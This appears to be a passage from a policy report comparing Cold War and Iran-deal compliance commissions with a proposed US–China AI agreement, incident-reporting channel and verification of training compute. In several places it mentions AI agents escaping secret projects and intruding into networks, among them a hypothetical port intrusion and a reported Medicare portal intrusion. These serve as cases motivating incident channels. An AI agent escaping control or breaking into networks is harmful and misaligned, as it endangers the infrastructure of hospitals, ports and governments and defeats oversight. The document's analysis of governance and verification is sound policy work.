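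A chair from outside the two main parties would help. Singapore or Switzerland, for example, could provide a non-voting chair to call meetings and record the date of every question and answer. The EU's experience as both coordinator and party shows why the chair should not also be a party. In August 2020 the coordinator publicly sided with those who said the United States had lost its right to snapback. The coordinator may well have been right, but a chair who rules on a member's rights will have trouble mediating with that member afterwards.

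More members would also mean more copies of every secret. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality* (2016) required each participant to protect the information in procurement proposals, with physical security where appropriate. For AI, limiting who receives the information would be safer. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing and perhaps the chair would need the details, while the Dutch delegation would need to know only that there had been an incident.

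### The US–China–Russia nuclear dialogue

The newest small group of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. After meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced that their governments would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks.

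China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi's published remarks did not repeat that condition, which was one hopeful sign. Less encouragingly, Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would cut his own arsenal by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

Disputes over other matters have ended previous talks between pairs of these states. China did not continue nuclear talks with the United States after November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. A third participant might keep a dialogue alive when two members quarrel, as the remaining members of the Iran commission did. But adding a third state also creates two more relationships that can break down, and gives each government reason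 to fear that the other two will combine against it.

This group would be a poor basis for an AI commission, because Russia makes neither leading AI models nor advanced AI chips. But the new dialogue would be a natural place to ask Russia to endorse the 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

### Which states might join?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed other members for an AI group. The strongest candidates have some control over where chips come from or go.

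| Candidate | What it could contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Export records for the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML produces | Already restricts sales to China, partly under American pressure |
| Taiwan | Production records for most of the world's leading AI chips | Beijing does not accept it as a state |
| South Korea | Records of the high-speed memory used in AI chips | Its chipmakers depend on both the American and Chinese markets |
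| Japan | Records of chipmaking equipment and materials | China would see another American ally |
| United Kingdom and France | Experts in testing models, and experience of the Iran commission | Little control over the supply of chips |
| UAE | Information about large data centres outside the two main countries | Depends on American export licences |

Taiwan is the most awkward case because an inventory of chips would be much weaker without its factories. Other international bodies have worked around its status. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and, alongside China, to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as "Chinese Taipei". An AI agreement could use a similar formula to let Taiwan supply production records, though Beijing might refuse even that.

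Most of these candidates could help without judging American or Chinese compliance. The Iran commission gave its procurement group different members and voting rules from the full commission. An AI agreement could go further by having the United States and China settle disputes between themselves and including the supplier states only in a group that tracked chips and reviewed exports. Beijing would then not face a majority of American allies when its own conduct was under review. The Dutch and the Koreans would still have a say over rules that affected their companies' sales, which would give them a reason to hand over the records.

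## Why did the commissions fail when trust collapsed?

The Iran commission could keep meeting without the United States, but the US–Russian commissions each needed both countries to take part. They failed in different ways. The SCC met regularly in the 1980s but settled none of the main disputes. The SVC held two sessions on a single Russian missile, in 2016 and 2017, and made no progress. The BCC did not meet again after 2021.

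### The SCC and the end of the SALT limits

SALT II let each side introduce one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its new type, then tested another missile, the SS-25, in February 1983. Moscow called the SS-25 a modernised version of the older SS-13. The treaty allowed modernisation if the throw-weight, roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that aims and releases them, stayed within 5 per cent of the original. The Americans estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 per cent greater than the SS-13's. According to Everard, the Soviets replied that the Americans had left out some of the SS-13's equipment and had included test instruments in the figure for the SS-25.

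The SCC could have checked this with the weights of a few components. But the Americans simply demanded an end to the SS-25 programme, according to the analyst Gloria Duffy, whom Everard quotes, and the Soviets never supplied the weights. The commissioners signed no agreements in Reagan's first term.

They kept meeting, however. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) prepared the Americans for the 29th session, in October 1985, and the 32nd opened a year later. Between those sessions, the United States gave up the SALT limits. On 27 May, Reagan (1986) announced in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the Soviet threat, not SALT, would now determine the size of American forces. He cited the SS-25, encrypted missile telemetry and the Krasnoyarsk radar.

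He also had objections to SALT II that no Soviet concession in Geneva could have met. The Senate had never approved the treaty, which would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. It allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with several warheads, although the United States had only 550 when it signed and planned no more.

Moscow asked for a special session of the SCC to discuss the decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*, the Soviets had refused an American request for a special session about Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Pentagon now wanted to refuse the Soviet request. Reagan overruled the Pentagon, and delegations led by two generals met in July. Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the Soviets claimed full compliance and rejected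 Reagan's proposal for mutual restraint.

By autumn 1986 the two sides had little left to discuss. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Matlock Chron September 1986 (8)* contains draft instructions for the October session, and under one option the American commissioner would not have raised SALT violations. If the Soviets complained that they had too little information about American concerns, he could reply that they had enough. In late November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by equipping its 131st heavy bomber with cruise missiles without retiring anything in exchange.

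It seems too strong to say, as a former arms control official did in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, that Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to use the SCC only for accusations. The commissioners had signed the common understanding on air-defence radars in June 1985, and in the 1986 draft the SCC was still the place to negotiate clarifications. The commission also lasted more than 15 years longer than the SALT limits, because both governments stayed in the ABM Treaty.

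### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2013, the United States raised its suspicions with Moscow about a Russian cruise missile, and in 2014 it publicly accused Russia of a violation. It later identified the missile as the 9M729.

American officials said Russia had cheated by using an exception in the treaty, which allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. They said Russia had used a fixed launcher to fly the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a truck. Each test might look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon.

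Washington waited until October 2016 to ask for a session of the SVC. Delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met in Geneva on 15–16 November, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) says both sides raised concerns and made no progress. Three months after the session, the press reported that Russia was deploying the missile.

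Each side withheld evidence that might have helped. The State Department said it had given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of test flights, but it did not publish the tracking data that would have let outsiders judge the missile's range. By the American account, Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name. Russia then said the missile could not fly more than 500 kilometres, but provided no test records to support this.

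Russia, for its part, alleged that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and that some American target missiles and armed drones broke the treaty. Washington rejected all these charges.

The SVC met again in December 2017, although Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had warned days earlier that new American sanctions could derail the session (TASS, *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty*, 2017). A 2018 column in The Moscow Times suggested that the commission work out a way for Russia to demonstrate the missile's range. Such a demonstration would have needed new procedures, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

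In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign attachés a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The Americans stayed away, saying that a display on the ground could not prove how far a missile flies. They were right, but they could have attended and asked for flight data. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, Russia suspended the treaty in response, and it ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the Americans tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using a launcher from the same family as those in Romania. Moscow took the test as proof of its complaint.

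### New START after the inspections stopped

The two governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic but kept exchanging data and notifications. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington suspended its wider arms control talks with Moscow but still wanted inspections to resume. In August, Russia temporarily barred them, saying that Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors and flight crews to get visas and other documents. The State Department replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

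Visas and flights were the kind of problem the BCC existed to solve. It was due to meet in Cairo from 29 November, for its first session since 2021, but Russia postponed the session the day before. Ryabkov gave technical and political reasons, including Ukraine, and said arms control was not "immune" to other events (the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible*). He insisted that the session was postponed, not cancelled. The arms control expert Andrey Baklitskiy thought the treaty was in no immediate danger (Meduza's *At last minute, Moscow postpones planned consultations with Washington*, 2022).

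At the end of January 2023 the State Department formally found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and refusing to convene the BCC. Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Washington was seeking Russia's strategic defeat and wanted to inspect nuclear bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. (Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base the previous December.) He added that any future talks must take British and French weapons into account.

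Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits until the treaty expired. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded during 2023 by withholding its own data, most notifications and telemetry, and by cancelling Russian inspectors' visas. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not. In 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

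New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties had used it in 2021. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, nonetheless blamed Washington for not extending the treaty, in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Washington did pass up Putin's September 2025 offer to keep the limits informally for another year.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it did not last. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in October 2026 that the two countries had no treaty limits, no tacit arrangement and no talks on a successor to New START. It said the Americans did not want to restrict their arsenal while China was building up its own. A few Cold War agreements on reducing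 risk remain, including the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The three-way nuclear dialogue announced in Shenzhen has not yet replaced New START.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | SCC in the 1980s | SVC, 2014–19 | BCC, 2020–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach the commission could not settle | Important, but the SCC survived it | Central | Came after inspections had stopped |
| A wider conflict | Serious, but the two sides still signed texts | Made compromise harder | Central |
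| A party no longer valued the treaty | Reagan disliked SALT II from the start | True of Russia, and later of the United States | Russia kept the limits but gave up inspections |
| No next step after deadlock | Washington acted alone | Washington withdrew | Countermeasures changed nothing |

Hostility over Ukraine cannot explain why the two commissions fared so differently, because the same two governments were handling New START and the INF Treaty at the same time (second and third columns). In 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, New START's BCC was settling details about radiation detectors and reporting dates, and inspectors were visiting missile bases, while the INF Treaty's SVC was deadlocked.

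What each government gained from the treaties better explains what happened to the commissions. New START limited the weapons each side feared most and let each inspect the other's. The INF Treaty stopped Russia from building missiles that some of its neighbours, including China, could build freely. Putin complained about this in 2007, long before the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, he mentioned China's missiles as well as Russia's violation.

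Concluding that a government did not value a treaty merely because it broke or left it would be circular. Putin's 2007 complaint and Reagan's attack on SALT II in his 1980 campaign are useful evidence because they came before the breach or withdrawal. Official statements of support are poor evidence either way. Mizin notes in *INF Treaty Compliance* that the US and Russia were still reaffirming the INF Treaty on its thirtieth anniversary, in December 2017.

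A treaty could survive an unsettled breach. The ABM Treaty survived the six-year Krasnoyarsk dispute because Moscow wanted that treaty and hoped for another.

A wider conflict explains the BCC's failure better than it explains the other commissions' failures. War alone doesn't explain it, because the SCC kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States armed the resistance. But by late 2022, Ukraine was attacking Russian bases that American inspectors had a right to visit. Moscow may also have thought it could use the inspections as leverage, since the Americans had said they wanted them to resume.

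The lack of a next step affected how these disputes ended more than whether they ended badly. Washington had a next step under New START, but its countermeasures failed to bring Russia back. The Iran deal had a series of steps and also collapsed. The INF dispute is the most likely exception. If the treaty had required a government to demonstrate a disputed missile's range within, say, 90 days, the Americans could have asked for a demonstration in 2013. A refusal would have been fairly good evidence of a violation, years before the deployment.

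### Did the commissions fail, or only the treaties?

The commissions failed mostly because the treaties did, or at least because the governments lost interest in them. Russia cancelled the session at which the BCC could have addressed the visa problem, so the BCC can hardly be blamed for not solving it. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Special Brief Deep Cuts INF*, by American, Russian and German experts, argued that the SVC could help resolve the missile dispute, but only if both sides were politically committed to the treaty.

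Still, the design of the commissions made some of the damage worse. The SVC had been idle for 13 years when the Americans revived it. The officials who had settled the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk had long since left their posts, and Russia was close to deploying the 9M729. An annual session would have raised the question three years earlier, though it would not have made Moscow honest.

The SCC relied on voluntary information, which hurt it in the SS-25 dispute. A rule listing what each side must disclose about a modernised missile would have given the commissioners more than accusations to discuss.

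### What would be worse for AI

Cheating on these treaties brought limited gains, so both governments could spend years arguing without much risk. Duffy argued that the SS-25's extra throw-weight added very little to its military value, which came mostly from its mobility. A few battalions of 9M729s did not threaten the survival of American nuclear forces either.

A secret training run could benefit a violator much sooner. At the 300 MW site described earlier, a run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 135 days, and the developer would then have the finished model. No one could watch the developer delete every copy of it, the way American satellites could watch the Soviet Union tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar. The five years between the first public accusation over the 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty would also be a very long time in AI, because a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut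 the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 243.

The advantage from cheating could also last. Suppose a Chinese developer secretly uses 10²⁸ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁷. If the limit stayed fixed, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would let an American developer match the result legally in about two years, because 3²·¹ is roughly 10. But if the limit fell as fast as efficiency improved, the honest developer would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A falling limit is better for safety, but it makes undetected cheating more valuable.

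Fear of being cheated would therefore be harder to contain under an AI agreement. The United States needed time to develop a missile in response to the 9M729, but an American company with idle chips could start a larger training run the day after Washington lost confidence in the agreement. Because Beijing would know this, it might start its own run first.

Sanctions would probably also cause trouble sooner for an AI agreement. They obstructed New START only after 11 years, but the US already has Chinese AI institutes on its trade blacklist. A Chinese engineer who was refused a visa for an inspection in Virginia would have much the same complaint as the Russian inspectors had in 2022.

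### What might be milder

A US–China agreement would include China, whose absence helped to undermine the last two treaties. No third country is yet close enough to the US and China in AI to make either regret complying. This could change if developers elsewhere caught up by using published models.

A country that cheats on an AI agreement could also endanger itself. An undeclared SS-25 missile posed no special danger to Moscow, but an AI agent that escaped from a secret Chinese project might attack Chinese networks first. Beijing therefore has its own reason to keep such projects under control, though not necessarily to stop them.

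Whether a commission could survive a loss of trust depends largely on what the agreement covers. Under an agreement to report AI incidents, a government that hid one would avoid some embarrassment but gain no lead in AI. If Beijing reported an escaped agent three days late, Washington could complain, keep its own reporting rules in force and wait for the next case. It would have little reason to withdraw from the agreement, and the commissioners would have time to find out why the report was late.

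## Can a compliance channel be kept apart from political crises?

Neither side would have much reason to cheat on a duty to report AI incidents, but either government could still stop using the channel over something unrelated, such as an arms sale to Taiwan. China cut off talks with the United States in this way in 2022 and again in 2024. Some channels between Washington and Moscow lasted through worse crises, partly because of their design.

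### Channels that kept going

The American and Soviet navies kept holding their yearly reviews under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people aboard. American officers accused Soviet ships of dangerous manoeuvres during the search for the wreckage, so the navies had complaints to deal with at the 1984 review. Between the shootdown and that review, the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles in protest, but it did not leave the naval reviews.

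Political crises could still disrupt the reviews. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, and the Pentagon cut back the social events planned for the Soviet delegation's visit that summer. The Soviets postponed the visit, but the navies met later that year.

Missile-launch notices have lasted even longer. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. A month later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, seemed to say that all notifications had stopped, but he said the next day that launch notices would continue. The United States kept sending its notices too.

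In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not cover that type of missile, but the Kremlin said Russia had sent Washington an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch.

### Channels that China cut

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China announced eight countermeasures within days. It cancelled talks between senior commanders, an annual meeting on defence policy, and the maritime safety meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, illegal migration, cross-border crime and legal assistance. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, 20 months later, and the two sides have held them twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime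 working groups in 2027*.

American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, the first in years. American officials then complained that China had given no substantive answer to their proposals. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it would not discuss another round, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

China has also left calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline unanswered, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. This happened after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the mid-air collision of 2001. China left a separate defence line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and again in 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. By contrast, Lawfare notes that American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the invasion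 of Afghanistan. The technology was similar, so whether the hotlines were used depended on whether leaders wanted to talk.

| Channel | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea reviews | Afghanistan, 1979; Korean airliner, 1983 | The navies kept meeting |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Russia's suspension of New START, 2023 | Both sides kept sending them |
| MMCA meetings | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | None for 20 months |
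| MMCA meetings | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 and 2025 | Continued |
| US–China nuclear talks | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | China halted them after one round |

### What protected the survivors?

Equal benefit has the best support. The United States and the Soviet Union both had ships that could collide, and neither wanted a missile test mistaken for an attack. The US–China channels benefited the two sides less equally. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones patrol near America's, and Beijing has long complained that safety rules make those patrols easier. The nuclear talks were about China's growing arsenal, which Washington wanted to know more about and Beijing preferred not to discuss.

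Launch notices had another advantage: they didn't require meetings. Officials can protest visibly by cancelling a summit or a delegation's visit, but stopping a routine message between duty officers makes a poor protest and could endanger the country that does it. China seems to see some value in such notices too. In September 2024, two months after halting the nuclear talks, it gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although no agreement between them required this.

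Narrow scope and professional staff probably help, but they did not keep the maritime meetings going in 2022. The meetings dealt almost entirely with safe behaviour at sea and in the air, and military officers ran them. The American participants in 2025 came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard (Heraldez 2025, *The United States lndo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*). The maritime meetings did continue after the arms sales that ended the nuclear talks in 2024. One took place in November 2025, in the same week as a $330 million arms deal with Taiwan that Beijing condemned (TAG24, *US and China hold "frank and constructive" talks on maritime security*).

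The format had changed little between 2022 and 2025, but the wider relationship was different because Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and President Trump had reached a trade truce with Xi in October 2025. China's navy still used its statements on the talks to criticise American patrols, so the forum was still political, but the two governments had decided to tolerate this.

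The effect of low publicity is harder to assess. The Incidents at Sea reviews attracted little attention, which made them less useful for protest, but the US–China maritime meetings were also obscure, and Chinese officers still stopped attending in 2022. A fixed schedule did not prevent that, and New START's requirement of two sessions a year did not get Russia to attend. A fixed schedule may make it easier to resume meetings, since neither side has to ask the other for one, but the maritime meetings resumed only after the two presidents agreed.

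There are too few cases to separate the effects of these features cleanly, but the comparison suggests that a channel is safest from political crises when both sides would lose something of value if it closed and when they can use it without meeting publicly.

### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

The most detailed proposal for a standing US–China channel on AI incidents comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side gets something practical or strategic from them. Their AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) would have four functions:

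- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, and the two governments would introduce the structure in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and cover military and civilian matters. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone that flies too close to a ship, to adapted versions of existing defence channels.

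In the earlier example of a Chinese company's AI agent that breaks into an American port, the shared definitions would determine whether the intrusion counted as an incident, and the notification procedure would govern how Beijing told Washington. In the later review, which is the function closest to the SCC's work, officials could ask why the warning took six days.

AIRID takes the maritime agreement as its model, which is risky given the 20-month gap. The choice is still reasonable because the maritime meetings are among the few regular US–China security talks that have lasted for decades, and China did eventually return to them. But one cancelled meeting should not stop everything else, so the notification staff would need standing permission to keep working if the coordinating group's representatives refused to meet after a crisis in Taiwan.

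Karson and Koh's preview of related research at the same institute goes further in keeping politics out. It proposes a voluntary channel for sharing only technical facts, not for assigning blame or exchanging intelligence. Attacks that one side attributed to the other's government would be handled elsewhere. Routine exchanges would keep the channel in use between emergencies. The State Department might run the American end with help from CAISI's model testers, and China's foreign ministry might work with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

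One argument for using civilian agencies is that military ones may be especially sensitive to political shocks. The evidence for this is mixed. Five of the eight areas in which China cut cooperation with the United States in 2022 were civilian, including climate change, on which both countries said they wanted to work together.

Their definition of an incident is also narrow, covering only events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. A channel limited to such rare emergencies would give the governments little practice using it, so the routine exchanges would have to cover smaller incidents.

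Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the official dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are voluntary, they don't limit either side's AI development, and they have no verification or enforcement. On this view, they should make each country more transparent to the other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The measures could last because a government gives up little by continuing them, but it would also lose little by leaving and would break no obligation.

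In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for developing "a habit of talking" first. Such a habit would help with practical matters, such as knowing which office to contact at three in the morning, but it would not have helped the callers in 1999 and 2001 if the officials on the other end had no permission to answer.

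### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Data centres anywhere now need a licensed supply of chips if they provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

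The rule was a serious blow to China, which got an estimated 24 per cent of its AI computing from rented foreign computers and another 22 per cent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. It also strained an unwritten bargain, described in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept selling it critical minerals.

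China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The US rule still took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. China's account of the meeting did not mention the chips.

The maritime talks also went ahead in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and officers from both countries agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Since China had cancelled the same meetings over Pelosi's visit, this is some evidence that it can keep them separate from political disputes when it wants to. But the talks took place in the week that Xi was hosting Trump, when a cancellation would have embarrassed Xi too.

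China then passed up an easy way to retaliate. It had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, and could have let the ban resume without announcing anything new. On 24 November it extended the suspension by two months. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), said China was separating the chip dispute from the trade truce but kept "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

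Relations soon worsened again. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and five days later Beijing put new export controls on certain advanced robots. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China justified the robot controls on national security grounds and included the chip rule in a list of grievances on 1 December. China has not publicly linked the controls to the rule. By 4 December, when its foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", it had announced no countermeasure specifically aimed at the rule.

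The test is not over, since the AI dialogue's session planned for 27 November is still unconfirmed and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's restraint may also have little to do with the dialogue. Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, and restricting mineral exports is a stronger threat than walking out of talks that had barely begun.

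The official dialogue has little protection if that restraint ends. It is part of the trade consultations, so a breakdown in trade talks could stop it. Scott Bessent's Treasury Department, which leads the American side, also helped write the chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A Chinese official who told Bessent's team about an incident at a rented data centre in Malaysia might help the Treasury find an unlicensed facility.

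Even a better arrangement could not fully separate an agreement limiting training compute from the issue of chips, because the commissioners would need to know where the chips were. Incident reports are easier to separate, because Beijing can say that an agent has escaped and which networks it attacked without saying where it was running.

### Suspension as a bargaining tool

A government may cut a channel because the other side values it. China called its 2022 cancellations countermeasures. When it reversed one of them in November 2023 by agreeing to resume cooperation against illegal drugs, Washington took a Chinese police forensic institute off its trade blacklist in return. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that Beijing would seek similar concessions for joining an AI channel. A better design would not prevent this, and might make the channel a more tempting target because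 it would be more useful to Washington.

The United States also delays or breaks off talks in response to political crises. It postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing over a Chinese balloon in 2023 and broke off arms control talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI agreement would therefore need to protect its compliance channel from suspension by either government.

The objection is right that no clause can force an official to attend a meeting or answer a telephone. But cutting a channel is good leverage only when the other side loses more. In their best answer to the objection, Karson and Koh argue that both governments must see roughly equal risks, and they find some signs of this. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". If Beijing stopped exchanging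 warnings about escaped AI agents, Chinese hospitals and ports would lose those warnings too.

This answer works less well for inspections, because the country that suspends them might gain from doing so. If China suspended visits to its data centres for 20 months, as long as it stopped the maritime meetings, a developer at the 300 MW site described earlier could complete four training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time.

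### What could continue during a suspension?

The most obvious protection is to keep technical contacts separate from diplomatic ones. CAISI's engineers could keep exchanging test methods with Chinese laboratories even if diplomats refused to meet. But officials in either country would stop if their leaders told them to, and those with AI expertise are easy to overrule because, as Asia Society found, they often lack authority. Contacts between companies or universities could last longer, though they could not speak for a government. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recommends starting with the most tractable areas, which would at least give both sides work they could continue without appearing to make a concession.

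Automatic notifications have a better record than telephone lines. A written notification also arrives whether or not anyone has permission to talk. The existing defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent spreading through networks.

Notice of an AI incident cannot be as automatic as notice of a missile launch, however. A military schedules a test launch in advance, while a company may discover an intrusion weeks after it happens, and someone must then decide whether it is serious. The governments could automate the next step. Once a company's report met the agreed threshold, the national office would send a short notice within 24 hours unless a named senior official stopped it in writing. A busy or timid duty officer would then have less reason to delay, although a determined government could still block the notice.

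The two offices could also exchange a test message every day, much as American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. If the messages stopped, both governments would know within a day that the channel was down, instead of finding out during an emergency.

The clearest legal protection would be a list of duties that continue during a suspension, such as incident notices and limits on training runs. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a right to suspend a treaty normally applies to the whole text unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise. Putting notifications in their own agreement would be safer still. Russia's launch notices came under a separate 1988 agreement, so Russia could suspend New START without affecting them. It could also look tough at home while keeping an arrangement it found useful.

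If inspections under a compute limit were suspended, the most useful duty to keep in force would be record-keeping. Under the commitment scheme described earlier, developers give the other side short codes that commit them to the contents of their training files. If Beijing stopped inspections for six months after an arms sale to Taiwan, Chinese developers could still email the codes and store the files. When visits resumed, the Americans could choose segments from the whole six months to check.

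The check would come too late to stop a run, but a developer could not easily alter the record of its declared runs while the inspectors were away. If the codes also stopped, Washington would learn within days that the dispute affected the limit as well as the visits.
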